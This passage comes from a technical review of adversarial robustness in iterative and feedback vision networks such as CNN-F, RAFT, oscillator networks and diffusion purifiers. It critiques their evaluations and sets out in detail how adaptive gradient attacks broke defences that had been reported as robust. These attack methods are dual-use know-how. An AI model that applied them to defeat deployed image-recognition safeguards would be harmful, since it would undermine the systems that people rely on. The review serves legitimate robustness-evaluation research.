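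A simple repair is to start the end-to-end search from the first-pass perturbation and return the best image found along the way. This attack can't do worse than the first-pass attack, because its starting point already fools the network on every image where the first-pass attack succeeded. Accuracy under it would be at most 48.72% for averaged outputs. Any further drop would show how much the attacker gains by exploiting the feedback.

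Even for the attacks that the team ran, per-image robust accuracy, which counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack, may be lower than the reported minimum. With averaged outputs, the network misclassifies 19.73% of images without an attack. Assuming that neither attack corrects any of these mistakes, the first-pass attack fools the network on another 31.55% of images, and the end-to-end attack on another 25.25%. If the first-pass attack worked on every image where the end-to-end attack did, robust accuracy would be 48.72%. If the two attacks worked on entirely different images, it would be 23.47%. The true figure is probably much closer to 48.72%, since some images are easier to attack than others by any method, but calculating it would require the results for individual images.

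### What the gradient-free and transfer checks add

Huang and colleagues knew that poor gradients could make their network look more robust than it was, so they added SPSA and a transfer attack. In both the main test and the ablations, SPSA never reduced accuracy more than PGD did when both attacks targeted the final output, so this comparison showed no sign of gradient masking.

However, SPSA was a weak attack in this experiment. It left the plain network with 66.61% accuracy, whereas PGD reduced it to 42.31%. Since SPSA missed many adversarial examples on the plain network, whose gradients are sound, it may also have missed many on CNN-F.

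On the plain network, PGD with real gradients lowered accuracy by 24 points more than SPSA with its noisy estimates. On CNN-F's last output, end-to-end PGD lowered accuracy to 49.35%, only 2 points below the 51.46% under end-to-end SPSA. BPDA's approximate gradients may therefore have been little better than noisy estimates. If accurate gradients gave the same 24-point advantage over SPSA on CNN-F, accuracy would fall to about 27%. This extrapolates roughly from one network to a different one, but it suggests how much further a better end-to-end attack might lower accuracy.

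Accuracy was 66% to 67% under the transfer attack, far higher than under the first-pass attack. Transferred perturbations are usually weaker than ones made for the target network, so this result is only weak evidence of real robustness.

The team defends the end-to-end figures by arguing that an attacker may not have access to the network's intermediate outputs, and so could only attack it end to end. In that case, a developer may prefer a network with higher end-to-end accuracy, even if it does slightly worse under the first-pass attack. The argument is reasonable for a service that accepts images and returns only a final label or set of scores. It doesn't apply once an attacker has the weights, because anyone who can run the network can stop after the first pass and read the scores. The BPDA attack also needs the weights, so it does not represent an attack by an outsider.

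SPSA is the better model of such an outsider because it needs only the final scores. Under SPSA, both main versions of CNN-F were easier to fool than the plain network, with 51.46% and 58.83% accuracy compared with 66.61%. Some ablated versions did slightly better than the plain network, and the best, which reconstructs the third block and averages its outputs, had 70.15%. Feedback may make the final output more sensitive to changes that SPSA can find, though the comparison with the plain network's first-pass scores is imperfect because the two networks had different training losses.

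The paper reports no test with AutoAttack, whose Square Attack component would have been a useful check because it needs only the network's final output and no gradients. When Croce and Hein retested defences with AutoAttack, accuracy was more than 30 points below the reported figure in eight cases. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. CNN-F's 6.6-point lead on CIFAR-10 is small compared with the drops Croce and Hein found, and an attack that handled the network's operators properly could remove it.

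## Does robustness grow with the number of iterations?

CNN-F's accuracy under first-pass attacks rose with more iterations, and attacks on the Predify networks succeeded slightly less often at later ones. Neither result shows that iteration itself makes a network robust, because "the number of iterations" can mean four different things:

- how many iterations the network ran during training, which shapes its weights;
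- how many it runs at test time before it gives a label;
- which iteration's output the attacker tries to change;
- how many iterations the attacker differentiates through, or the gradient depth.

Papers often give a single number for all four. Changing one while holding another fixed can create a trend or hide one.

### How the counts interact

The linear two-pixel network shows how an attack's effect depends on which iteration the attacker targets. The network's reading after $t$ iterations is $x_1+2\cdot0.5^t x_2$, and a reading below 0.5 is an error. The table gives the readings after an attack on the clean image $(1,0)$ with an $L_2$ budget of 0.6, for different target iterations.

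| Iterations run | Attack on the first pass | Attack on the iteration that gives the label | Attack on the tenth iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.34 | −0.34 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The largest $L_2$ budget that the network withstands rises from 0.22 with no iterations to 0.35 with one, 0.45 with two and 0.49 with three, and then levels off at 0.5. An attack on the tenth iteration gives a flat line and so does not show this improvement. An experimenter who used only the first-pass attack would conclude that three iterations defeat the attacker, but the network is wrong at every setting when the attacker targets the output that supplies the label.

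Robustness can also appear to grow with iterations because the attacker's gradient doesn't reach back far enough. Suppose the same network takes steps of 0.01 instead of 0.5, so it corrects itself very slowly, and the budget is 0.3. An attacker differentiates through the last ten iterations and treats everything earlier as constant. If the network runs for ten iterations, this gradient is complete, and the attack lowers the reading to 0.38. If it runs for 20, the gradient no longer includes the first guess, so the attacker lowers only the first pixel and the reading is 0.70. The network seems to have become robust, but an attacker with the full gradient could still lower the reading to 0.42. In practice, Mansingh's team found that their attack on settling networks kept growing stronger until it covered about 70 iterations.

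Changing the number of training iterations produces a different network, whose weights may be better or worse for reasons unrelated to how the iterations affect an attacked image. Wen's apparent seven-point gain on clean images came from comparing seven networks trained separately with different numbers of iterations.

A fair comparison keeps the weights fixed and varies only the number of iterations at test time. For each number of iterations, the attacker targets the final output and differentiates through every iteration. The attacker should also try perturbations made for other iteration counts, in case gradients through more iterations are less useful to the attack.

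### RAFT at 1, 6 and 12 iterations

A study of motion vision comes close to this design. RAFT is a network that estimates optical flow, the movement of each point in a scene from one video frame to the next. It starts with a rough estimate and refines it repeatedly while looking at the same two frames. It never reconstructs the frames from a higher layer, so it iterates without generative feedback. Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, used RAFT as a comparison for a model of the fly's visual system. (The fly model is recurrent too, but it updates once per video frame, so it does not iterate on a fixed input.)

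The task was to decide whether an approaching sphere or cube would hit the observer. The team kept RAFT's weights fixed and trained a small decoder to predict "hit" or "miss" from RAFT's final hidden activity. The attacker changed the texture on the object's surface, using a differentiable 3D renderer to backpropagate the gradient from the video to the texture. PGD ran for 100 steps from two random starts.

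The robustness score is the average accuracy over a range of perturbation budgets, so a network that made no errors would score 1. The budgets apply to a transformed version of the texture and have no equivalent in pixel steps such as 8/255.

| Network and attack | 1 iteration | 6 iterations | 12 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT, PGD, $L_2$ | 0.625 | 0.657 | 0.766 |
| RAFT, PGD, $L_\infty$ | 0.674 | 0.703 | 0.793 |
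| Retrained RAFT, PGD, $L_2$ | 0.531 | 0.516 | 0.524 |
| Retrained RAFT, PGD, $L_\infty$ | 0.631 | 0.651 | 0.632 |

The original RAFT became more robust to these white-box attacks, which use the network's own gradients, as the number of iterations increased, with most of the gain between 6 and 12. Carlini–Wagner attacks also succeeded less often, and with 12 iterations none of them made the network misclassify 80% of the frames. But Garcia-Duran and colleagues found that more iterations did not change robustness to transfer attacks or to NES (natural evolution strategies), a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from random trials.

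Real robustness could produce this pattern if the black-box attacks were too weak to reveal the improvement. NES was certainly weak, because at each step it estimated the gradient for a 128-by-128 texture from 15 random samples. If the loss is nearly linear, the cosine similarity between such an estimate and the true gradient is only about 0.03.

Gradients that are harder to optimise through would produce the same pattern. With 12 iterations, the gradient passes through 12 rounds of refinement, and PGD may find fewer of the textures that fool the network. NES and transfer attacks don't use RAFT's gradients, so this difficulty would not change their success.

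The transfer scores support this second explanation. At 6 iterations, RAFT scored lower under $L_\infty$ PGD (0.703) than under the transfer attack (0.744), as expected. At 12 iterations, it scored higher under PGD (0.793) than under the transfer attack (0.741), so textures made for other networks did more damage than textures made for RAFT itself. Using the lower score at each setting (0.703 and 0.741) cuts the gain from 0.09 to about 0.04. An attacker who picked the more damaging texture for each trial would lower the scores at least this far.

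RAFT's standard code also blocks part of the gradient. To keep training stable, it treats the current flow estimate as a constant at the start of each iteration, so only the hidden activity carries a gradient from one iteration to the next. An attack that uses this code unchanged gets the full gradient with one iteration but only part of it with 6 or 12. This would make RAFT look more robust as the iterations increase. It is unclear whether the team's attack restored the missing gradient path.

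Some of the improvement may still be real. RAFT with 12 iterations was also the most robust of the three versions to random noise on the frames and to flicker, and those tests do not use gradients. But it was the least robust to fog and to a shaking camera, so the extra iterations did not help against every kind of corruption.

The retrained version complicates both explanations. The team trained it on a single collection of animated film scenes, with the coarse sampling of a fly's eye and 12 iterations per example. Its white-box robustness hardly changed with the number of iterations at test time. If refinement always made a network more robust, or always made its gradients harder to use, the scores should have risen here too. The effect must therefore depend on the weights or the input. With only one trained copy of each network, it could also be specific to that copy.

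All of the attacked trials showed a real collision, so a decoder that tends to output "hit" when its input is confusing would score well without being more robust. Attacks on near misses would have tested for this. It would also be useful to test textures that fool RAFT at 6 iterations on RAFT at 12, and start the white-box search from the ones that still work.

### Oscillator networks and the cost of extra steps

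In the oscillator networks, more steps went with lower robustness. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, introduced the underlying design, known as AKOrN. Each neuron is an arrow $x_i$ of length 1 that can point in different directions, and one step turns it according to

$$x_i\leftarrow\Pi\Big[x_i+\gamma\Big(\Omega_i x_i+\mathrm{Proj}_{x_i}\big(c_i+\textstyle\sum_j J_{ij}x_j\big)\Big)\Big]$$

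Here $c_i$ is the push from the image or the previous block of layers, $J_{ij}$ is the push from other neurons, and $\Omega_i$ gives the neuron its own rotation. The projection keeps only the part of the push that turns the arrow, $\gamma$ sets the step size, and $\Pi$ restores the length to 1. Connected neurons tend to line up or point in opposite directions. A change to a few of them may have little effect because their neighbours pull them back.

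These networks are iterative but do not use predictive coding. No layer predicts the activity of another, there is no prediction error to reduce, and later blocks send nothing back to earlier ones. The number of steps is the number of updates within each block, so a network with three blocks and three steps makes nine updates in total.

Miyato and colleagues trained their networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them with AutoAttack at $L_\infty$ 8/255, averaging gradients over the random starting states. Robust accuracy was 58.91% for a convolutional version and 51.56% for one with an attention layer in its last block. In an ablation, another version had a robust accuracy of 64.9%, and removing the projection reduced this to 0.1% while clean accuracy rose from 84.6% to 89.9%. Iteration alone does not make these networks robust, since the version without the projection also iterates.

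Adding pretraining to AKOrN gave Habibi and colleagues the oscillator network described earlier, Oscillatory Predictive Learning, with 76.63% robust accuracy compared with 64.98% for AKOrN alone. In a sweep of settings, they compared three steps per block with five:

| Steps per block | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Points lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86.81% | 76.63% | 10.2 |
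| 5 | 65.36% | 54.05% | 11.3 |

Robust accuracy fell by 22.6 points and clean accuracy by 21.5, so the attack lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount in both networks. The five-step network is mainly a worse classifier, and the comparison gives little evidence that extra steps make an image easier to attack.

The team trained each of these networks separately, so the number of steps changed both in training and at test time. The longer network may simply have been harder to train. A five-step network had a clean accuracy of 53.56% after 50 epochs each of pretraining and fine-tuning, and 65.36% after 400 of each. Running the trained three-step network for five steps would have isolated the effect of the extra steps.

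Comparing single networks is also risky because the results can vary widely. The sweep lists the same settings twice, once with a robust accuracy of 75.85% and once with 30.13%. Either some unlisted setting differed or two training runs with the same settings differed by about 46 points. The headline figure of 76.63% is more dependable because it has a standard deviation of 0.76 points over five runs.

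The dimension of the oscillators mattered far more than the number of steps. With four-dimensional oscillators instead of two-dimensional ones, robust accuracy dropped to 0.03% with three steps and 0.02% with five, although clean accuracy was about 92% in both cases. Habibi's team suggests that four dimensions give the network enough freedom to absorb a perturbation without disturbing the agreement between neurons, but has not tested this.

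Miyato's team trained a network on Sudoku puzzles with 16 steps, then ran it for more steps at test time. On puzzles with fewer given digits than those in training, the extra steps raised the share it solved from 17% to 52%. The network's energy, which is low when connected neurons agree, also kept falling on these harder puzzles after levelling off on the familiar ones. Extra steps can therefore help a trained oscillator network with a difficult input. But nobody had chosen these puzzles to mislead the network, and an attacker would look for inputs on which lowering the energy leads to a wrong answer.

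The 76.63% isn't a worst case, since the transfer attack described earlier left only 70.59%. The transfer attack was also stronger under the $L_2$ norm with a budget of 0.5, where it left 78.52% and PGD left 82.11%. Without the pretraining, the transfer attack on AKOrN was the weaker one under $L_\infty$, leaving 67.05% compared with 64.98% for the white-box attack. Pretraining therefore added 11.7 points against the white-box attack but only 3.5 against the transfer attack. As with RAFT, the gain was much larger in the test that depends on the network's gradients.

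Random starting states are not the main cause of the gap between PGD and the transfer attack, since a version with a fixed start had almost the same robust accuracy (76.81%) as the random one. Running PGD for longer did not close the gap either. It lowered accuracy to 79.80% with 10 steps, 76.51% with 50 and 76.10% with 100, so accuracy had nearly stopped falling while still well above its level under the transfer attack.

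### Iteration with and without feedback

A network with feedback has to iterate, so a comparison with a single-pass network can't separate the two effects. Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2025), in *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models*, avoided this problem by iterating both networks. (The study appeared in the journal *Patterns* in 2026 as *Robust inference via top-down feedback and neural variability in recurrent vision models*.)

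Their networks have three convolutional layers and run for ten steps on CIFAR-10. In every network, each layer receives its own previous activity. Half of the networks also have a connection from the top layer back to the bottom one, where a learned layer merges this feedback with the signal from the image. Nothing computes a prediction error, so these are not predictive coding networks either. The two kinds have almost the same number of weights, about 1.6 million. The team trained half of each kind with dropout, which silences each unit with a probability of 50%. There are ten networks for each of the four combinations, so lucky training runs are much less likely to distort this comparison than the ones above.

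All the networks learned to classify images at every step, so their accuracy is meaningful throughout. Accuracy on clean images averaged about 70% over the ten steps.

The adversarial test was weak because it used a transfer attack that didn't account for feedback or iteration. The team trained a separate two-layer network, computed a one-step FGSM perturbation on it and fed the perturbed images to the recurrent networks. The perturbation stayed the same at all ten steps, so changes in accuracy over the steps come from the recurrent networks alone. The test didn't measure how these networks would perform if the attacker targeted the tenth step.

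As the budget grew, networks with both feedback and dropout reached the highest peak accuracy and maintained it best over later steps. At high budgets, feedback also helped networks trained without dropout. This doesn't fit well with the study's broader conclusion that feedback gives robustness only in combination with dropout. The results on Gaussian noise fit that conclusion better, since networks with feedback but no dropout were less accurate there than those with neither.

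The noise test gave the iterations an extra advantage. Greco and colleagues added fresh noise to the image at each step, so a network received ten different noisy versions over ten steps. Any network that combines information across steps can average out some of that noise, but not an adversarial perturbation that is identical each time.

More steps did not always improve robustness, and an analysis of the networks' activity suggests why. In feedback networks trained without dropout, the relation between the upward and downward signals changed abruptly from about the sixth step, while it stayed steady in networks trained with dropout. Dropout may keep a network from depending on any single unit, which would make errors less likely to build up as activity circulates. Training and testing both used ten steps, so it is unknown whether the benefit would last if the network ran longer.

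Even the best of these networks was not very robust by the usual standard. At a budget of 0.03, close to 8/255, the plotted accuracies are roughly 40% to 50% under a single-step attack made for another network. Adversarially trained networks keep 74% to 75% accuracy under far stronger attacks.

The team also varied the number of steps by stopping each network once its prediction was certain enough. On clean images, networks with feedback and dropout took about half as long as those with neither and lost about 10% in accuracy. As with the hybrid network's stopping rule, an attacker could exploit this by causing a high-confidence prediction of the wrong label at an early step.

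*Deep Feedback Models* includes a more direct control. Its network sends a summary of its top-level activity back to the input and then runs again from the bottom, five times in all. The control version sets the summary to zero after the start but keeps the same number of passes, number of weights and amount of computation. The tests used medical images, and the scores are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The middle column averages the published results for five collections of images, and the right-hand column averages the results for retina images with eight types of corruption.

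| Network | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass (ResNet-50) | 0.874 | 0.683 |
| Five passes without feedback | 0.896 | 0.688 |
| Five passes with feedback | 0.895 | 0.697 |

On clean images, the whole gain came from iterating, and feedback added nothing on average. On corrupted images, the gain was small, with about a third coming from iteration alone and the rest from feedback. Feedback helped with all eight corruptions except Gaussian noise, where the single-pass network did best.

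The results on ImageNet, with pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, do not show greater resistance to noise. Without noise, accuracy was 41.83% with feedback and 36.31% for the single-pass network. At the highest noise level, it was 27.80% and 26.04%. The feedback network was more accurate throughout, in large part because it classifies images better even without noise. But its lead shrank from 5.5 points to 1.8, so it lost more accuracy to noise than the single-pass network did.

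Every test used five iterations, and further iterations would probably have little effect. The network multiplies the update at step $t$ by $e^{-t}$, so the five updates have weights of 1, 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.02. If the updates are similar in size, all the steps after the fifth would together add less than 1%. This decay makes the network settle whether or not its label is correct. The experiments did not include an adversarial attack, although an end-to-end one would have to unroll only five passes.

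### The trends side by side

Of the experiments in the table, the RAFT one is closest to a fair comparison because it kept the network's weights fixed and attacked the output at each setting. The Predify tests may have done the same, if their gradients covered every iteration.

| System | Iterations compared | Same weights? | Attack | Effect of more iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predify | From 0 upwards | Yes | Targeted BIM, PGD and HopSkipJump | Slightly fewer successful attacks, with exceptions |
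| CNN-F on Fashion-MNIST | Varied at test time after training with 5 | Yes | First-pass PGD | Accuracy rose |
| RAFT | 1, 6 and 12 | Yes, apart from the decoder | White-box PGD and Carlini–Wagner | Robustness rose |
| RAFT | 1, 6 and 12 | Yes, apart from the decoder | NES and transfer | No change |
| Retrained RAFT | 1, 6 and 12 | Yes, apart from the decoder | White-box PGD | Little or inconsistent change |
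| AKOrN on CIFAR-10 | One setting | – | AutoAttack with averaged gradients | Not measured |
| Oscillatory Predictive Learning | 3 and 5 per block | No | AutoAttack with averaged gradients | Clean and robust accuracy both fell |
| Networks of Greco and colleagues | 1 to 10 | Yes | One-step transfer | Accuracy lasted best with feedback and dropout |
| *Deep Feedback Models* | 5 only | – | None, only noise and corruption | Not measured |

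## What adaptive attacks did to related iterative defences

Nobody appears to have published an independent attack on CNN-F, the Predify networks or any other predictive coding defence. But outside researchers have repeatedly attacked other defences that iterate at test time, some of which work much like predictive coding.

### Nine defences that optimise at test time

Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences that adapt to each image before labelling it. Some purify the input by changing the image before passing it to a fixed classifier, as the repair network of Ganjidoost and Orchard does. Others adapt the model by changing the classifier's activities or weights, as Predify and CNN-F do. All nine are iterative. Seven need an extra network, three involve randomness, and one needs a collection of other images.

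The attacker knew everything about each defence except its random draws. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, except for the defence that corrects every layer, which was tested at only 2/255. The last column compares each defence's running time with that of the classifier alone.

| What the defence does at test time | Reported accuracy | Re-tested accuracy | Classifier alone | Running time |
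|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets features settle under a differential equation (SODEF) | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Raises the loss for all classes at once | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Raises confidence in the first label | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Lowers a detector's estimate that the image was attacked | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Restores structure shared by altered views of an image | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
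| Takes one gradient step on a learned objective | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Makes the labels of altered views agree | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Corrects the activity of every layer | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Denoises the image with a generative model (ADP) | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Accuracy fell in all nine cases, and by more than half in four. Croce's team concluded that none of the defences significantly improved on static ones, which do the same computation for every image.

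Five of the defences were added to classifiers that adversarial training had already made robust. The reported gains over the classifiers alone were about 3 to 13 points. In the re-test these gains disappeared, and four of the five defences made the classifier less robust. This is a bad sign for CNN-F, whose 6.6-point lead over an adversarially trained network is similar in size. The comparison isn't exact, because CNN-F learned its own weights and was not added to a classifier that was already trained.

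Like Predify, the other four defences protect classifiers that have little or no robustness of their own. All four kept some benefit under adaptive attack, but only ADP's was large, and its 33.7% is still far below what adversarial training achieves.

The most effective attack differed from case to case. For example, the defence that adjusts the image to raise the classifier's confidence in its first label can hardly ever change that label, but it makes the loss so flat that attacks based on gradients or class scores make little progress. Croce's team used RayS, a search that needs only the predicted label, and measured 66.6% robust accuracy both with and without the defence. A label-only search would also be a useful check on generative feedback, because it doesn't rely on gradients or class scores.

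SODEF is relevant to predictive coding because it shows that an attacker can move even a stable equilibrium by changing the image. Its designers chose stable equilibria, to which nearby activities return, and expected this to protect the label. Croce's team attacked it with perturbations made on the classifier alone. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim instead computed gradients through the settling process, and AutoAttack then reduced accuracy to 49.28%, compared with 53.69% for the classifier alone.

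### The closest relative of predictive coding

The defence that corrects every layer, known as closed-loop control, resembles predictive coding more than any of the others. It adds an adjustable offset to the activity of each layer in a trained network. Let $a_i$ be the activity of layer $i$ and $R_i(a_i)$ its reconstruction from a compressed version, which comes from principal component analysis or a small autoencoder. At test time, gradient descent adjusts all the offsets together to reduce, in outline,

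$$\sum_i\|a_i-R_i(a_i)\|^2$$

The network then makes a final pass with those offsets and gives its label. As in predictive coding, the method reduces a sum of squared reconstruction errors over the layers. The main difference is that each layer is reconstructed from itself, so no information passes down from higher layers.

The designers argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because an attacker would have to push the offsets to zero and the gradient of the optimisation was too hard to calculate. Croce and colleagues reject both arguments, because the network can give a wrong label with nonzero offsets and an approximate gradient may be good enough.

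At each step of their attack, the attacker runs the defence on the current image, treats the resulting offsets as constants and computes the gradient of the final pass, without differentiating through the optimisation. With 20 PGD steps, this lowered accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%. AutoAttack's version of PGD lowered it to 5.6%.

The 34.5% comes from a model that Croce's team trained, after searching for settings that worked, because the designers' trained models were not available. The designers had reported 50% at this budget and 11% at 8/255. A better-tuned copy might have kept slightly more accuracy. Still, the attack is simple enough that the designers could have run it themselves.

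The same shortcut could also be tried on Predify. An attacker could save the feedback predictions from the last iteration, hold them constant and differentiate the final upward pass. The attacker would need to unroll all the iterations and try the full gradient only if this crude attack failed.

### Purifying images and classifying by generation

Moving an attacked image back towards natural ones is an older idea than most of these defences. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, including two that purify images with a generative model.

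PixelDefend adjusts pixels towards values that its model considers likely, given the other pixels. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 9% under an attack that used BPDA. Defense-GAN searches the pictures that a generator can produce for the one closest to the input, then classifies that picture. This directly tests the argument that feedback returns an image to the manifold. Athalye's team found that the generator could produce misclassified pictures close to the original MNIST digits, so even a perfect search would have failed. The actual search did not always return such a picture unchanged, which made the defence harder to attack, and the team's BPDA attack succeeded on only 45% of the digits. Part of Defense-GAN's remaining robustness therefore came from errors in its search, and a better optimiser might have made the defence easier to fool.

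A generative classifier uses the model more directly, by picking the class that best explains the image, much as a generative predictive coding network does when it infers a label. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, including a generative classifier. That result and the blended photographs of Fetaya and colleagues are evidence that judging an image by how well a model can explain it does not by itself stop an attacker.

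### Diffusion purification

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to the attacked image, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. Yujia Huang and Anima Anandkumar worked on CNN-F before working on DiffPure.

Nie's team proved that clean and attacked images become statistically more alike, or at least no less alike, as noise is added. They also bounded the distance between the purified image and the clean one by the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the amount of noise. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the content of the picture. Neither result limits what an adaptive attacker can do. In the original tests, DiffPure beat adversarial training by up to 5.44 points of accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

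Later evaluations of DiffPure and related purifiers gave much lower figures. The figures below are all for CIFAR-10 at $L_\infty$ 8/255. GDMP is a version of DiffPure that keeps pulling the image back towards the input while removing noise, and DISCO predicts the clean colour of each pixel with a single network.

| Defence | Earlier accuracy | Re-tested accuracy | Change in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
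| DiffPure | 74.38% | 46.84% | Adjoint gradient replaced by one from a shortened process |
| DiffPure | 62.11% | 48.05% | Errors in the exact gradient corrected |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% | BPDA replaced by a gradient from a shortened process |
| GDMP | 24.53% | 19.53% | Shortened process replaced by exact gradients |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% | BPDA replaced by direct gradients |
| MimicDiffusion | 92.67% | 25.78%, by majority vote | Missing gradient path restored |

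Lee and Kim measured the 46.84%, 24.06% and 0.00%. The other three re-tested figures come from Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*.

Independent estimates of DiffPure's accuracy under attack now agree fairly well: Lee and Kim report 46.84%, Kassis 48.05%, and Du and colleagues, using full gradients, 45.69%. The ordinary classifiers behind DiffPure have 0% accuracy under attack without it, so it provides some protection. Part of that protection comes from randomness, since Liu and Wei found much lower accuracy when the attacker knew the random draws.

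Purification can also weaken the protection a classifier already has. Lee and Kim put a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier with 69.03% robust accuracy. Adding and removing 100 steps of noise lowered this to 58.24%, and 200 steps lowered it to 52.97%. So purification with a much better generative model still follows the pattern in Croce's results, helping an undefended classifier but harming a robust one.

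### Keeping the picture close to the input

GDMP's guidance, which pulls the image towards the input, serves the same purpose as clamping the image in a predictive coding network. Without it, a purifier can drift to a different picture. But the input contains the perturbation, so guidance also lets the attacker influence every step.

Lee and Kim tested GDMP with two kinds of guidance and with none:

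| Guidance | Clean accuracy | BPDA | PGD with gradients from a shortened process |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared pixel difference | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Under BPDA the three versions look equally robust. When the attack uses better gradients, the version whose guidance gives the highest clean accuracy is the least robust. The designer of a predictive coding network makes a similar choice when deciding how much weight to give the pixels and how much to give the predictions, and a weak attack would not reveal the resulting loss of robustness.

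### Exact gradients and the errors they exposed

*DiffAttack* (2023) lists three reasons why AutoAttack had failed against diffusion purifiers: vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. Kassis's team found that several later attempts to compute exact gradients were also flawed. In one case, rounding caused the software to recompute each denoising step at a slightly different time from the one used in the forward run, so the gradient was for a slightly different process. Other attacks averaged too few random draws.

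The evaluation of MimicDiffusion had the most serious fault. This purifier generates a new picture from pure noise, and the attacked image influences it only through guidance. The guidance is a gradient, so the attack needs second derivatives. The original evaluation left them out, so its attack had no meaningful gradient to follow. When Kassis's team included them, accuracy fell from 92.67% to 25.78%, even though the new figure is based on a majority vote over 128 purifications, which should favour the defence.

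The same fault would give an attacker a gradient of exactly zero for a predictive coding network that starts from the same neutral state for every image, because the image would affect the network's activities only through the gradient steps that update them.

The measured accuracy of a purifier with random draws also depends on how failures are counted. An experimenter can purify each attacked image once, take a majority vote over several purifications, or count the defence as failed if any purification leads to a mistake. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that a single purification understates the risk because an attacker can submit the same image again. Their attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 22.66% when one mistake in ten purifications counted as a failure, and to 10.16% after Kassis's team corrected the attack's gradients. Neither figure is comparable with the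 48.05% for a single purification. A deterministic feedback network gets the same score under all three methods.

Attacks designed for diffusion models added little once the gradients were exact. *DiffAttack* uses extra losses at intermediate denoising steps. With exact gradients and a majority vote, it and plain AutoAttack both left DiffPure with 39.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with a vision transformer as the classifier, plain AutoAttack was stronger, leaving 32.81% accuracy compared with 42.21% for DiffAttack. Someone attacking a feedback network should therefore try intermediate losses as well as the ordinary end-to-end loss, but not rely on them.

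Kassis and colleagues also made an attack that spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels. It reduced the accuracy of DiffPure and GDMP to between 0% and 3.13%, even with majority voting. But the attack constrains its changes using a measure of visual similarity, and they may exceed the usual limit of 8/255 at individual pixels, so the result is weak evidence about robustness within that limit.

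Exact gradients are still not standard practice. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) describes the gradients of the full GDMP defence as impossible to calculate and uses a shortened process instead. *NADD* (2026) also uses a shortened process wherever full gradients cannot be computed. The methods of Du's and Kassis's teams remove most of the memory problem, so infeasibility is a weaker reason for avoiding exact gradients than it used to be.

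### Defences that kept part of their gain

After lowering the figures for other purifiers, Lee and Kim proposed their own. It purifies the image eight times, using little noise at first and more later, and averages ten runs. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55.82%, nine points above DiffPure's but ten below that of a comparable adversarially trained network. On ImageNet at 4/255, it achieved 42.15%, compared with 39.11% for the best adversarially trained network in the comparison. This is one of the few cases in which an iterative defence beat adversarial training, although the attack used approximate gradients and only 20 steps.

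More rounds of purification raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy. When the defence used three rounds, the most effective attack covered only two, and when it used five, the most effective attack covered three. Gradients through the whole defence were evidently less useful. Lee and Kim correctly attacked at several depths and reported the lowest accuracy, and tests of predictive coding networks with many iterations should do the same.

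*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) is another reply. Its purifier repeatedly moves the image towards a target built from several denoised versions of it, some made with more noise than others. The paper also describes a faulty test of CLIPure, a rival that purifies images using CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIPure had reported 91.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the software had treated its optimisation steps as constants, which left out derivatives the attack needed. With these restored, Wesego and Rooshenas measured 0.0%. They had an interest in the outcome, but anyone with the code can check for a fault of this kind.

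The main results for TARO also use an approximate gradient. The basic version had 88.27% accuracy with that gradient, but 71.09% when AutoAttack was run through the full optimisation on 128 images. A second version adds a model, trained on attacked images, of what perturbations look like. It had 86.91% accuracy with the approximate gradient and 87.50% under the full attack.

If it held up, 87.50% would be well above the 74% to 75% that adversarial training achieves, but there are good reasons for caution. The full attack should have been stronger than the approximate one, yet an older purifier in the same comparison had 74.22% accuracy under the full attack and 64.96% under the approximate one. AutoAttack may be a poor choice here. Lee and Kim found it much weaker against DiffPure than PGD with averaged gradients. DiffPure's accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD. Running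 PGD through TARO's full optimisation would be a better test.

Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues responded to Croce's findings by giving up iteration. In *Robust Feature Inference* (2023), they change a trained network's last layer once, before it sees any test images. They take the main directions in which the network's features vary and give each direction $u$ a score for class $c$:

$$s_c(u)=\lambda\,(\beta_c^\top u)^2$$

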